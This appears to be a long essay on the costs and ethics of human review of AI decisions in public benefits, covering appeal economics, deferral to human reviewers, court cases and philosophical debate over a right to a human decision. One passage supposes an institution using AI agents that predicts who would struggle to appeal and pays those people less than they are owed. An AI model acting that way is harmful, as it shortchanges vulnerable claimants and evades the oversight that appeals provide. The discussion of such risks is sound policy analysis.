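The total cost of review is the number of adverse decisions multiplied by the appeal rate and the cost of each review. If an AI system issues a million refusals a year at five cents each, the agency spends $50,000 on them. Reviewing even a small share of them costs far more.

| Appeal rate | Appeals | Cost of review | Multiple of the cost of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $300,000 | 6 |
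| 5% | 50,000 | $1.5 million | 30 |
| 20% | 200,000 | $6 million | 120 |

The cost of correcting an error also depends on who appeals. Suppose 1% of the million refusals, or 10,000, are wrong. If 3,000 of the 10,000 appeals concern wrong refusals, then 30% of the people wrongly refused have appealed, but only 0.7% of those rightly refused. This difference is plausible because people often know things about their own case that the agency does not. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, made this the main economic argument for letting the losing party start an appeal. An agency that picked refusals at random would have to review 125 files to correct one error, at a cost of $3,750. With appeals, it would need to review about four files, at a cost of $125.

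A better AI system weakens this advantage. If the error rate falls tenfold and people's willingness to appeal stays the same, 300 wrongly refused people will appeal, along with about 7,060 rightly refused ones. The number of appeals falls by only about a quarter, while the share with merit drops from 30% to 4%, below the break-even point. AI-written appeals could weaken the advantage further. In the extreme case, where the error rate stays at the original 1% and software appeals every refusal, reviewers would correct 8,000 errors and introduce 49,500 new ones, at a cost of $30 million.

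An institution can save money by looking briefly at appeals before deciding whether to review them fully. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) analyses this for courts. In its example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary look reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. On these figures, the court should spend nothing on a case whose initial chance of success is below about 23%. Between 23% and 69% it should take the preliminary look, and above 69% it should go straight to a full appeal, because the look would probably confirm the need for one. Shavell estimated that about three-quarters of American appeals fail, so the potential savings are large.

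He proposed letting appellants choose between the two routes, since they have the best initial idea of their chances. But they do not pay the court's costs or their opponent's, so they will appeal somewhat more often than is best for society.

### Cost disease

The price gap between human review and AI decisions will probably widen even if reviewers never become less efficient. The reason is what economists call cost disease, an idea from William Baumol. Wages rise even in jobs that haven't become more productive, because workers would otherwise leave for other jobs. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have risen along with everyone else's.

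Listening to someone explain why she missed a deadline is similar. Suppose the $30 review takes half an hour of a caseworker's time, and pay in the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year above inflation. After 35 years, the same half hour would cost about $60 in today's money. Meanwhile, the cost of the AI decision could fall from five cents to a fraction of a cent.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on a similar gap. The cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They also expect fewer people to be able to verify results, because junior staff learn by doing routine work, and an organisation that automates that work stops training its future experts. A benefits agency without junior caseworkers would eventually have trouble finding senior ones to hear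 appeals. This prediction is theoretical, but the mechanism is straightforward and would make experienced reviewers more expensive.

There are two reasons to be less gloomy. First, cost disease depends on other employers competing for the same workers, so if AI puts many capable clerks out of work, the agency might hire reviewers cheaply. Second, as Baumol himself argued, a society suffering from cost disease is getting richer. If productivity has doubled elsewhere, people can afford a $60 review at least as easily as they once afforded a $30 one, even if an AI decision is far cheaper. But the agency's ability to pay depends on whether any of the new wealth reaches its budget.

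### Who pays

If the provider pays for each appeal, it has a reason to make fewer mistakes, but an equally good reason to make the appeal option hard to find. Charging the applicant instead removes the provider's reason to hide that option, but it also discourages people with good cases.

From July 2013, Britain charged a single claimant £390 to bring a simple employment tribunal claim and £1,200 for others, such as unfair dismissal, with reductions for some people on low incomes. The government wanted to move costs from taxpayers to users and deter weak claims. Claims fell sharply and stayed low, and the fall was greatest for those involving little or no money. In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously found the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. The court reasoned that even a fee the claimant can afford can prevent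 access if it makes a modest claim irrational to bring.

The same logic applies to much smaller sums. If a customer has an even chance of recovering a wrongly charged $40, an appeal is worth $20 on average, so a $30 fee would leave the customer $10 worse off on average. If winners got the fee back, the customer would instead come out $5 ahead on average. But the UK Supreme Court did not accept that recovering fees after a win is enough, because people who lose also have a right of access.

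When the public pays for human review, other applicants may face delays. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, warned that if many people opt out of even trivial uses of AI, such as a check for blank boxes on a form, a benefits agency may have to run two systems side by side. Everyone else would then wait longer. American unemployment offices paid 97% of claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60% when applications surged. Human decisions can also be flawed. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals of federal food assistance involved a wrong decision by a person or a failure to give proper notice.

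That second figure strengthens the case for AI decisions more than it weakens the case for human review. If human first decisions are this bad, replacing them with better AI decisions could free up a good deal of money, some of which could pay for appeals.

### Sending only some cases to people

An institution that cannot afford to review everything could try to predict which reviews are worth having. Computer scientists call the decision to hand a case to a person deferral. The rule that Yu and colleagues used has three steps:

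1. Estimate the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, and multiply it by the cost of that error.
2. Add the cost of a review to the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.
3. Send the case to a person only if the first amount is larger.

In the salmon example, missing a dangerously warm day counts 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm counts three times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, the rule sends a "safe" prediction to a person if the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only if it exceeds 33%. A benefits agency that followed the same reasoning would review refusals when there was even slight doubt, and would review approvals much less often.

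Simpler methods did better. Yu and colleagues measured cost per day, with one review as the unit. Their elaborate risk estimate led to review on 44% of days and a cost of 0.567. An older rule based only on the software's confidence led to review on 31% of days and a cost of 0.416. When they lowered the cost of a missed warm day from 100 reviews to five, their method had a slightly higher cost than automation alone.

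A fully automatic system adjusted to err on the side of caution cost 0.596, almost as little as the elaborate method. This is awkward for defenders of human review, because an agency worried about wrongful refusals could get much of its benefit by having software approve doubtful claims.

When the researchers moved the software to ten other river stations, it was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time. A safeguard detected unfamiliar data and sent every case to a person. That was the cheapest policy at eight stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and their number was unlimited. An agency that had cut its review staff to fit normal conditions would be short of reviewers just when its software began to fail.

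Sending a case to a human reviewer also delays the other cases in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy given this delay. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a review costs $30. With no queue, the system should send a case to a reviewer whenever its own chance of being right is below 97%. If the backlog is so long that one more case adds $170 in delay costs, the total cost of a review rises to $200 and the threshold falls to 80%. A claimant whose refusal is 90% likely to be right would get human review when there is no queue, but not when the backlog is this long.

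Saketos and colleagues' model assumes that experts are always right, which makes review look more reliable than it is. But it captures an important problem with learning from experience. If a system gets feedback only when an expert checks its answer, and it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it will stop deferring those cases and never get the feedback that would correct the error. Their solution is to use a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy on any kind of case with little feedback, so that more of those cases go to experts at first.

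An institution can have people review only certain parts of each case, rather than choosing which cases they review. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, had inexpensive AI models assess all of them, and added human judgments on only a few. Human judgment helped most on aspects where people's opinions varied in ways the AI could not predict and where that variation affected the final score. With one of the three AI models, adding human judgments on evidence, originality and significance gave predictions of reviewers' average scores that were off by 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. Predictions from human judgments on all ten aspects, without AI, were off by 0.481. With the other two models, the error using human judgments on three aspects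 was within 0.013 points of that all-human result.

Some human input was clearly necessary. Left to decide on its own, one of the models accepted 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. But choosing the aspects where AI and people seemed likely to disagree most worked much less well, so an agency should not assume that the biggest disagreement deserves the most attention.

Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract human judgments from old reviews, so nobody in the study did less work, and they make no claim about hours saved. A reviewer has to read the whole paper whether she answers three questions or ten, and a caseworker hearing an appeal would probably have to read most of the file too. The method also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. They recommend that institutions always reserve such matters for people, which in their data added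 one question and reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

### Can an institution ration a right?

If an institution grants review only when it predicts a benefit, a person can no longer get review simply by asking. Review could still be a right under this rule, and not just a service, because legal rights to procedure have always had limits. Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, imagined that juries of twenty-five would convict slightly fewer innocent people than juries of twelve. Almost nobody thinks a country violates the rights of everyone it tries with twelve jurors, even though it chose the smaller number partly to save money.

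Dworkin argued that an innocent person who goes to prison suffers an injustice in addition to the pain of prison, and that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves that injustice out. He concluded that people have a right to procedures that give it proper weight, and a right to have the authorities weigh it consistently from one person to the next. Both rights hold even when ignoring them would make society better off overall. He thought they applied in civil cases too, where the injustice may be smaller.

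On this view, an agency can publish a rule that claims under $50 get a ten-minute review and claims over $5,000 get an hour. The agency sets the rule before anyone knows whom it will hurt, and the rule treats similar people alike. Rationing by individual prediction is harder to defend. Dworkin held that a government may not deliberately impose a much greater risk of injustice on some citizens than on others, and a prediction can do this if it is systematically too confident about people with foreign names or irregular work histories, for example. The queue rule could also treat two people with identical claims differently because one applied in December, though a published rule of that kind might be no less fair than a lottery.

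There is also a practical objection, because predictions of which decisions need review usually rely on the same data as the decisions. Software that had confused a patient's prescriptions with her dog's might well have given the result a very high confidence score and put her near the bottom of the list for review. She knew that she did not take her dog's medicine, but the system did not have that information until somebody listened to her.

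The most defensible compromise is to give everyone who asks a brief review and limit who gets a full one. Each appellant would explain the problem to a person, who would decide whether to go further. If that first conversation costs $5 and a third of the 10,000 appellants go on to a full $30 review, the total is about $150,000, compared with $300,000 for giving everyone a full review. The saving is worthwhile only if the reviewers identify most of the good cases from these conversations, but they would at least have information that the software lacked.

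### What one appeal can do for other people

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing the importance of what the person might lose, the probable value of extra procedure, and the government's interests, including expense. Martin and colleagues want regulators to treat AI the same way, with more safeguards for a system that denies benefits than for one that reads scanned forms.

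Citron (2008) accepted that courts would make this calculation but thought they would get it wrong for software. In her example, a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's house and then slept on the streets. The state's benefits software did not class her as homeless, so she might have received less in food stamps. A caseworker might have misunderstood her story, or a programmer might have wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives, in which case every such applicant in the state had the same problem.

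An expert who can find out what went wrong in an automated decision will be expensive, and the expense looks absurd in a single case. But once a programmer corrects the rule, every later applicant benefits at almost no extra cost. Citron concluded that a court looking at one case counts all of the cost of better procedure and only a tiny part of the benefit. Hearings for suspended schoolchildren are different, because the school has to pay for each one.

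An appeal that reveals a faulty rule can greatly reduce the cost per correction. In the scenario with only 300 wrong refusals among the appeals, each correction cost $1,250. Suppose one of the 240 successful appeals reveals a faulty rule that also led the agency to refuse 5,000 people who never appealed, and finding and fixing it costs $50,000. The total cost rises to $350,000 but covers 5,240 corrections, at about $67 each. That is less than the $125 per correction in the scenario where AI made ten times as many mistakes.

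The agency gets this benefit only if somebody asks why the decision was wrong and reopens the other cases. A reviewer who has to close forty files an hour will probably just change the result and move on. Appeals are also one-sided, because hardly anyone complains about receiving too much. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly check a random sample of AI outputs, which would catch wrongful grants and mistakes nobody noticed. Random checks cost much more per file, but they cover people who do not appeal.

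The possibility of review can also prevent errors in cases that are never reviewed. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) models a decision maker who would like to depart from the correct decision but knows that the losing side can pay to appeal. He departs from it only as far as he can without making an appeal worthwhile. If the correct award is $1,000 and an appeal costs the claimant $100, he can award $900 without prompting an appeal. If an appeal costs only $20, he has to award $980.

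In the basic version of this model, nobody ever appeals. The review office has no cases and makes no corrections, so an accountant might recommend closing it, but awards would then start to fall. The cost per correction is therefore a poor measure of the value of review, especially where review is most effective as a deterrent.

Software doesn't worry about being overruled, but the company that buys it and sets its thresholds may, if reversals lose it money or embarrass it. But the same model implies that an institution using AI agents could exploit predictions of how hard each person would find it to appeal, treating confident customers correctly and giving everyone else slightly less than they are owed. Shavell also found that letting a higher court refuse cases weakens the threat of appeal, and an institution that rations review by predicted benefit would weaken it in much the same way.

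### Using AI to make review cheaper

AI might also reduce the cost of the reviewer's work. An agent could assemble the file, translate documents and mark the page where the payroll record contradicts the refusal. If this cut a review from thirty minutes to ten, the cost of a review would fall from $30 to $10, and the cost per correction in the bad scenario from $1,250 to about $417.

Cheaper review is not necessarily more accurate, however, and lower costs alone would leave the 5.9% threshold unchanged. AI would also have to improve the reviewers' judgment. If it reduced wrongful reversals from 5% to 1% and reviewers still caught as many wrong refusals, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. Reviewers in the bad scenario would then correct 240 errors and add 97. But they might also make fewer wrongful reversals simply because they had started deferring to the software. If they caught only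 30% of the wrong refusals instead of 80%, the threshold would be 3.2%, and review in the same scenario would again add slightly more errors than it removed.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. An assistant that summarises the file from the same mistaken record will give the reviewer a clear, well-organised account of the wrong person. Tan and colleagues recommend having the human form a judgment before seeing the AI's reasons. This precaution is easy to adopt, but it would use up some of the twenty minutes the agency had hoped to save.

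## Whether people are owed a human decision when the machine decides better

In the cost model, a human reviewer's only value is in the mistakes she corrects or deters, so an agency should stop paying her once its AI system is good enough. Some lawyers and philosophers think the agency would still owe people something that only a human can give, while others think it never owed them a human reviewer.

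A single case can help test the arguments. Suppose an AI system decides a million claims a year for a benefits agency and is right 99.5% of the time. The caseworkers it replaced were right 95% of the time, so the agency now makes 5,000 mistakes a year instead of 50,000. The system refuses a claim from Anna, whose documents arrived two weeks late because she was looking after her dying mother.

### Huq's search for a justification

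Huq would not give Anna a right to a human decision. His argument concerns decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data to predict well, such as welfare and bail decisions. He considers accuracy, the affected person's interests, how the state reasons, and the effects on society, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

On accuracy, Huq starts from American constitutional law, which requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision for each person. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than officials do, this standard favours the machine. Huq worries about errors that fall mostly on one race or sex, but officials can spread their errors just as unfairly and make more of them. Distrust of machines can also lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool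 for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and the human judgment that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

A person might want to take part in a decision for its own sake. Huq compares this with American defendants' right to choose their lawyer. Most defendants let the lawyer speak for them, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative and not their personal participation. He also does not accept that a human always shows more respect than a machine. An official may rank a claimant hastily, dislike her and air her failings in public, whereas a machine is impersonal. He suspects that people want a human to decide partly out of habit, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary.

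He spends longer on the chance to give reasons. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was unable to get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil made the story well known, and it seems to show exactly why people need a human. Huq has four replies:

- Reviewers add mistakes as well as removing them. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which were in effect a very simple algorithm, and the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.
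- The people who appeal will not all be Catherine Taylors. Some will be people with bad claims and good stories, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, and wealth or social class may predict who appeals better than merit does.
- The law often fixes in advance which facts count. If only income matters, nothing else a claimant tells a reviewer can help her.
- If the system's data leave out something important, the agency should improve the data for everyone. Rescuing people one at a time may delay that.

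Factual errors weaken the point about fixed rules. A law can settle which facts matter, but the agency can still get those facts wrong, as it did in Taylor's case. The point about better data also holds only if somebody has noticed the problem. Huq allows that individual reviews, alongside audits, might help to find systemic faults, which brings him closer to Citron's view that one appeal can help thousands of people.

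Huq then considers two duties the state might have. The first is to give reasons whenever it acts against someone, though police stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases usually come without any. The second is to judge people on their own behaviour and not on statistics about people like them, which he illustrates with an example from philosophy. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have guessed blue. A government that punished people on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, because people would face the same risk of punishment however they behaved.

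Huq thinks this matters for blame but much less for prediction, and most of the government systems he discusses make predictions. The distinction is useful in a benefits agency. Anna would have a serious complaint if the system accused her of fraud because people with her work history often cheat, but not if it refused her claim because her papers were late.

Finally, human decisions might slow the use of state power or keep the law open to change. Huq is sympathetic to this argument, but he doubts that individuals deciding separately whether to complain can do much about concentrated power. He tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a system that avoids flawed training data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines away from moral questions because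 he saw no prospect in 2020 that machine learning could answer them, but this is a technical limit that better AI could remove.

### From better decisions to a duty to automate

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with nearly all of this in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He also predicts that calls for a human decision may fade, and that people may eventually demand a right to decisions by machines. His evidence comes mainly from business. eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated tool for settling disputes, and customers who have needed it are more inclined to return than customers who have never had a dispute. He thinks many people would also choose an automated decision if the alternative were a perfunctory human hearing after years of waiting.

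The eBay result may arise partly because frequent traders have more disputes. An eBay customer who dislikes the tool can also shop elsewhere, while Anna has only one benefits agency. Surveys of what people prefer would be better evidence, but even a large majority in favour of machines would not settle what an agency owes to the minority.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would have the law forbid human intervention. She objects that legislators compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people now doing the job. She would compare the two on performance, the number of people each can serve, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, room for improvement, and liability. Aviation already has a rule of this kind. On some routes, aircraft may fly as little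 as 1,000 feet apart vertically only if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

Lobel's more relevant example concerns criminal records. Laws that let people clear an old record do little for those who never manage to apply, but automation can move that work from the individual to the state. The same idea might help Anna more than any appeal, because she would have had no deadline to miss if the agency's system could have collected her documents itself.

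Whether a machine "outperforms" a person depends on how much of the person's job is being compared. In the lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) points out that enthusiasts for algorithmic bail compare machines with judges only on predicting whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. A judge also has to weigh the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. An autopilot that holds its altitude fully satisfies Lobel's rule, but a bail system that predicts better than a judge has outperformed the judge at only one part of the job.

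Jeremias Adams-Prassl makes a different case against the right. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he examines its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency instead, by involving people before and after a decision and in overseeing the system, as well as in the decision itself. At Anna's agency, that could mean consulting claimants before anyone sets the deadline rule, letting her challenge the refusal, and giving an outside body the power to suspend the system. These measures are compatible with a right to human review, and her challenge might itself be a form of human review. The verdict of total failure also seems too harsh given the Uber fine.

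### What a person might add

Tasioulas acknowledges that human courts have serious problems, citing backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil, and American asylum judges who admitted anywhere from 5% to 88% of applicants. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may one day write judgments as good as any human's. His defence therefore concerns how an institution reaches a decision, and he names three things that a good result alone does not provide.

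He puts explainability first. People want to know why they lost, and they want the real reason to justify the decision. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. It gave the right answers, but an applicant would be entitled to complain about a benefits system that worked that way.

Another is answerability. A judge can commit herself to upholding the law and take responsibility for what she does to the person in front of her. The designers of an AI system also bear responsibility, but Tasioulas thinks theirs is too distant and diffuse to replace the judge's. He is thinking mainly of criminal punishment. Punishing someone treats him as a rational person who must answer for his actions, and part of the same respect may be that whoever punishes him can answer for her own.

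Tasioulas calls the remaining value solidarity. When one person judges another by standards that both understand, each recognises the other as a reasoning being. Mercy is part of this solidarity, since a judge moved to leniency by a defendant's abusive childhood can think that she might have ended up in his place. Tasioulas accepts that a machine could hand down the same lenient sentence, but believes it would mean something different.

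*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) proposes that in a democracy, anyone who makes a decision should be liable to face the same kind of decision, a principle it calls role-reversibility. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will therefore be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. They expect the usual defence of human judgment, that people catch disastrous errors which machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves.

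Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez argued in a February 2026 lecture that mercy is by definition undeserved, that legal rules cannot fully explain it, and that it will be "far harder to automate" than justice. This last claim is more modest and safer than the 2023 claim that mercy cannot be automated at all.

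Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves when the judges are human, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. For example, we may want judges to be vulnerable to the law so that they do not apply it carelessly or use it to favour their own class, but an AI judge has no class to favour. This objection succeeds only if role-reversibility has no value of its own, which its defenders deny.

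In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue against official discretion on grounds of freedom and equality. If a caseworker has discretion over whether Anna eats this month, the caseworker has power over her, and Anna has reason to be polite, grateful and perhaps a little afraid. Taking the discretion away removes that relationship.

Huq objects that nobody can have a right to mercy, because it is at the giver's discretion. That is true, but a person can have a right to ask for it. Prisoners in many countries may petition for clemency without being entitled to it, and the petition would be pointless if nobody with the power to grant clemency read it.

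### The case for a new human right

The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks the right to a human decision is on its way to becoming a universal human right. In his essay for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, he explains that it would then belong to everyone, regardless of status or conduct, whereas a data-protection right applies to people as consumers or "data subjects". It would also oblige states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials.

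Shany finds that new human rights usually gain acceptance through a moral claim, an analysis of the problem that weighs costs and benefits, and broad political support. Legislators have made the moral case for a right to a human decision by citing arbitrary power, discrimination, dignity and the chance to participate. They have also pointed to how fast AI is spreading and how uncertain its effects are. Legal recognition dates back to a French law of 1978 and now extends to China's 2021 privacy law and an African Union convention that came into force in 2023.

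The missing element is political support. Shany noted that the texts he studied tend not to claim it, though he expected this to change. In late 2023, a revised Council of Europe data protection convention that includes a version of the right had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. Legislators have since narrowed the right in several of the places described earlier, so the change he expected now looks less likely. Widespread adoption is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the laws differ on which decisions they cover and how much human involvement they require. Shany (2025) acknowledges in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that AI could raise human-rights protection in areas such as health and education. A state that insisted on human decisions in those areas might have to justify the treatment people missed while they waited.

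Tasioulas suggests a way to reduce that conflict. Part of the right may be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones. A country might then automate benefit claims and keep human judges for prison sentences and child custody. Anna could not complain on this ground about being refused unless her country had automated nearly everything else too. The right would be hard to enforce because no single agency would be to blame for breaking it.

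### Which arguments survive at 99.5%

Accuracy becomes a much weaker argument for human review as AI improves. Returning all million claims to the caseworkers would add 45,000 mistakes, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that. Review on request is easier to defend. Suppose the system refuses 200,000 claims, 2,500 of them wrongly, and that 30% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 2% of those rightly refused. The reviewers from the cost model, who correct 80% of wrong refusals and overturn 5% of right ones, would fix 600 mistakes and add about 200. If the system improved and wrongly refused only 250 people, the reviewers would fix 60 mistakes and still add about 200.

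The argument so far takes the 99.5% figure for granted, but someone has to decide which answers are right before anyone can count them. That is simple for Anna's date of birth, but sensible people disagree about whether a dying mother is a good enough reason for missing a deadline. Tasioulas argues that some apparent inconsistency between judges arises because some questions have several reasonable answers. For such questions, "accurate" may only mean that the system agrees with whoever chose the right answers.

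The demand for an explanation also weakens, though more slowly. Current AI systems can write Anna a clear letter about why they refused her, probably a better one than an overworked caseworker would send. But she cannot easily tell whether the letter gives the real reasons for the refusal. Researchers may solve that problem, so an argument for human decisions should not depend on it remaining unsolved.

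Benefits law protected the right to be heard before there were any rules about computers. *Contestability and Law*, a set of lecture slides, cites *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld John Kelly's complaint that New York City had ended his welfare payments without a full hearing. A hearing lets the decision maker learn something new, which an AI system could do well if it asked Anna why she was late and took her answer into account. A hearing also gives her the experience of telling another person what happened. Greater accuracy cannot replace that experience, but it matters only to people who want it, and some would rather not discuss a parent's death with a stranger from the benefits office. This favours letting Anna choose. Huq's observations about embarrassment also support giving her the choice, although he did not draw that conclusion.

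Answerability does not depend on the error rate. Anna can ask who refused her even if the system makes five mistakes instead of 5,000. The head of the agency can answer for buying the system and setting its rules, but has never heard of Anna. That is surely enough for a disputed $40 payment. It seems less adequate if she loses the flat because of the refusal, and Tasioulas gives more weight to his values where a decision is serious and requires balancing different considerations. But a caseworker who clears forty files an hour does not really answer for them either. Tasioulas replies that we can reasonably hope for better from a human but not from a machine. An agency that relied on this reply would need to give its staff enough time to make that hope realistic.

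Role-reversibility gives a clear answer in Anna's case, because a caseworker might one day lose her job and claim the same benefit. It is less helpful in other cases, such as visa applications. A citizen who decides them will never need a visa for her own country, so the arrangement fails the theory's test with or without AI. That may be right, but it means the theory cannot explain why replacing the visa officer with a machine would be a loss.

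Mercy can help Anna only if the rules allow the agency to excuse lateness. If late papers always mean refusal, a human reviewer can offer her only sympathy. Where the agency has discretion, the reviewer can respond to her story in a way that a machine, on Tasioulas's account, cannot. But another claimant with the same story and a sterner reviewer will then get nothing.

Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to change how much people care about this. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which applies set rules evenly. They argue that AI judges would encourage a shift towards codified justice and benefit from it. If they are right, people may stop asking for mercy because they have forgotten that anyone used to grant it. Coglianese's prediction could then come true without showing that Huq was correct.

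The arguments from answerability, role-reversibility and mercy can therefore hold even when AI is very accurate, but acting on them can mean more mistakes, and their defenders rarely estimate how many. If human reviewers fix 60 mistakes and add 200, the agency makes 140 more mistakes so that about 4,000 people can have a human decision. Someone might reasonably accept that, particularly since most of the added mistakes are payments to people who don't qualify. It would be much harder to accept if the added mistakes were wrongful refusals.

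### Could an AI hear the challenge?

A right to contest is weaker than a right to a human decision. The agency may let a machine decide, but the person affected can dispute the result and must get a real answer. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes such an individual right, modelled on due process and adapted to AI. The right would supplement audits and other controls on whole systems, so Huq's preference for systemic oversight is not in itself a reason to reject it.

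People agree more about the value of contesting decisions than about what contesting them involves. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters saw contestability as a way to protect individuals and thought it required the same processes as a challenge to a human decision, but they disagreed about its nature. The paper also distinguishes contestability from recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result and assumes that the decision was correct. A letter advising Anna to send her papers on time next year would provide recourse, but it would not let her contest the decision.

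Whether an AI reviewer could satisfy the right depends partly on the wording of the law. The GDPR lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision side by side. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) considers what follows if these are separate safeguards. Someone who contested a decision without asking for human intervention could receive a new decision from a machine and then contest that one too, in theory indefinitely. A sensible person would ask for a human at the start if she knew she could.

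The nature of the complaint matters more. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) treats a challenge as a request to verify that the system followed its formal specification in a given case. A machine could check that very well, and faster than any person. But the specification itself may be the problem. The Colorado software that did not count a woman staying with her sister as homeless may have worked exactly as programmed. If so, a reviewer that checked only for compliance would have rejected her challenge.

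An AI reviewer also needs to be independent of the system it reviews. Suppose it decides 99.5% of the cases that reach it correctly, but repeats any error caused by faulty records or assumptions it shares with the original system. If no errors have a shared cause, it corrects 995 of every 1,000. If 40% do, it corrects only 597, compared with 800 for the human reviewers in the cost model. AI and human reviewers correct about the same number when a fifth of the errors have a shared cause. The AI would still wrongly overturn far fewer sound decisions, about 5 in 1,000 compared with 50 for the humans, so it might reduce errors more overall even when it corrected fewer of the original ones. The 99.5% figure is generous, because cases that one system got wrong are likely to be hard for another.

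If the agency had lost Anna's papers, a well-designed AI reviewer with its own access to records could therefore give her most of what she needs. It could not satisfy her if she wanted a person to take responsibility for the refusal, and it could excuse her lateness only if the agency had given it that power. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which would suit complaints about the rule itself. Carers who kept missing the same deadline could challenge it together, and the agency would have to send someone with the authority to change the deadline.

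### What counts as a human decision

Anyone who defends a right to a human decision needs to know when an agency has honoured it. The literal meaning of "human decision" doesn't help, as Huq saw before AI agents were common, because nearly every machine decision has some human element. People choose the system's data, its goals and the score that leads to a refusal. He concluded that the right makes sense only as a requirement that a person use judgment after the machine has dealt with the individual. Even then, he found it unclear whether that person should reconsider the whole case or just check that the correct procedure was followed.

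Timing was a useful test when a machine produced a score and a human then read it. It works less well if the reviewer asks one agent to summarise the file and another to draft the reasons, then changes a sentence and signs, because both agents, like the reviewer, came in after the original decision. *The right to human decision*, the 2026 paper that raised the problem of hybrid deciders, discusses proposals that give human reviewers final authority over important decisions. It does not reject the right, but concludes that governments must deal with several practical challenges, including hybrid deciders, before they put it into effect. The EU has already put such a right into effect.

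A single definition of a human decision may be impossible, because people want one for different reasons and each reason requires something different. If the aim is accuracy, it does not matter who decides, and the best combination of people and software should do it. If Anna wants someone to hear her, a person has to listen to her account, though an agent may prepare the file. Answerability requires more, because the reviewer must understand the case well enough to defend the result as her own without referring Anna back to the software. She can still use an AI draft, much as judges sign opinions that their clerks have drafted, but not if she would have signed whatever the agent wrote. Role-reversibility requires that someone who could end up in Anna's position actually made the choice. For both answerability and role-reversibility, it is useful to ask the reviewer what would have led her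 to decide the other way.

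## Meaningful human control and the gradual loss of human influence

An agency could give Anna a reviewer who listens to her, understands her case and answers for the result, and still run a system that nobody really controls. The reviewer is responsible for one refusal, but she does not choose the deadline, the software's goals or the number of claims it decides. Philosophers have tried to define what it would take for people to control such a system as a whole. Some AI researchers argue that people could gradually lose influence over entire societies while every familiar procedure stays in place.

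### An idea from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Critics feared that robots would confuse civilians with combatants, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for a wrongful killing. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person lives.

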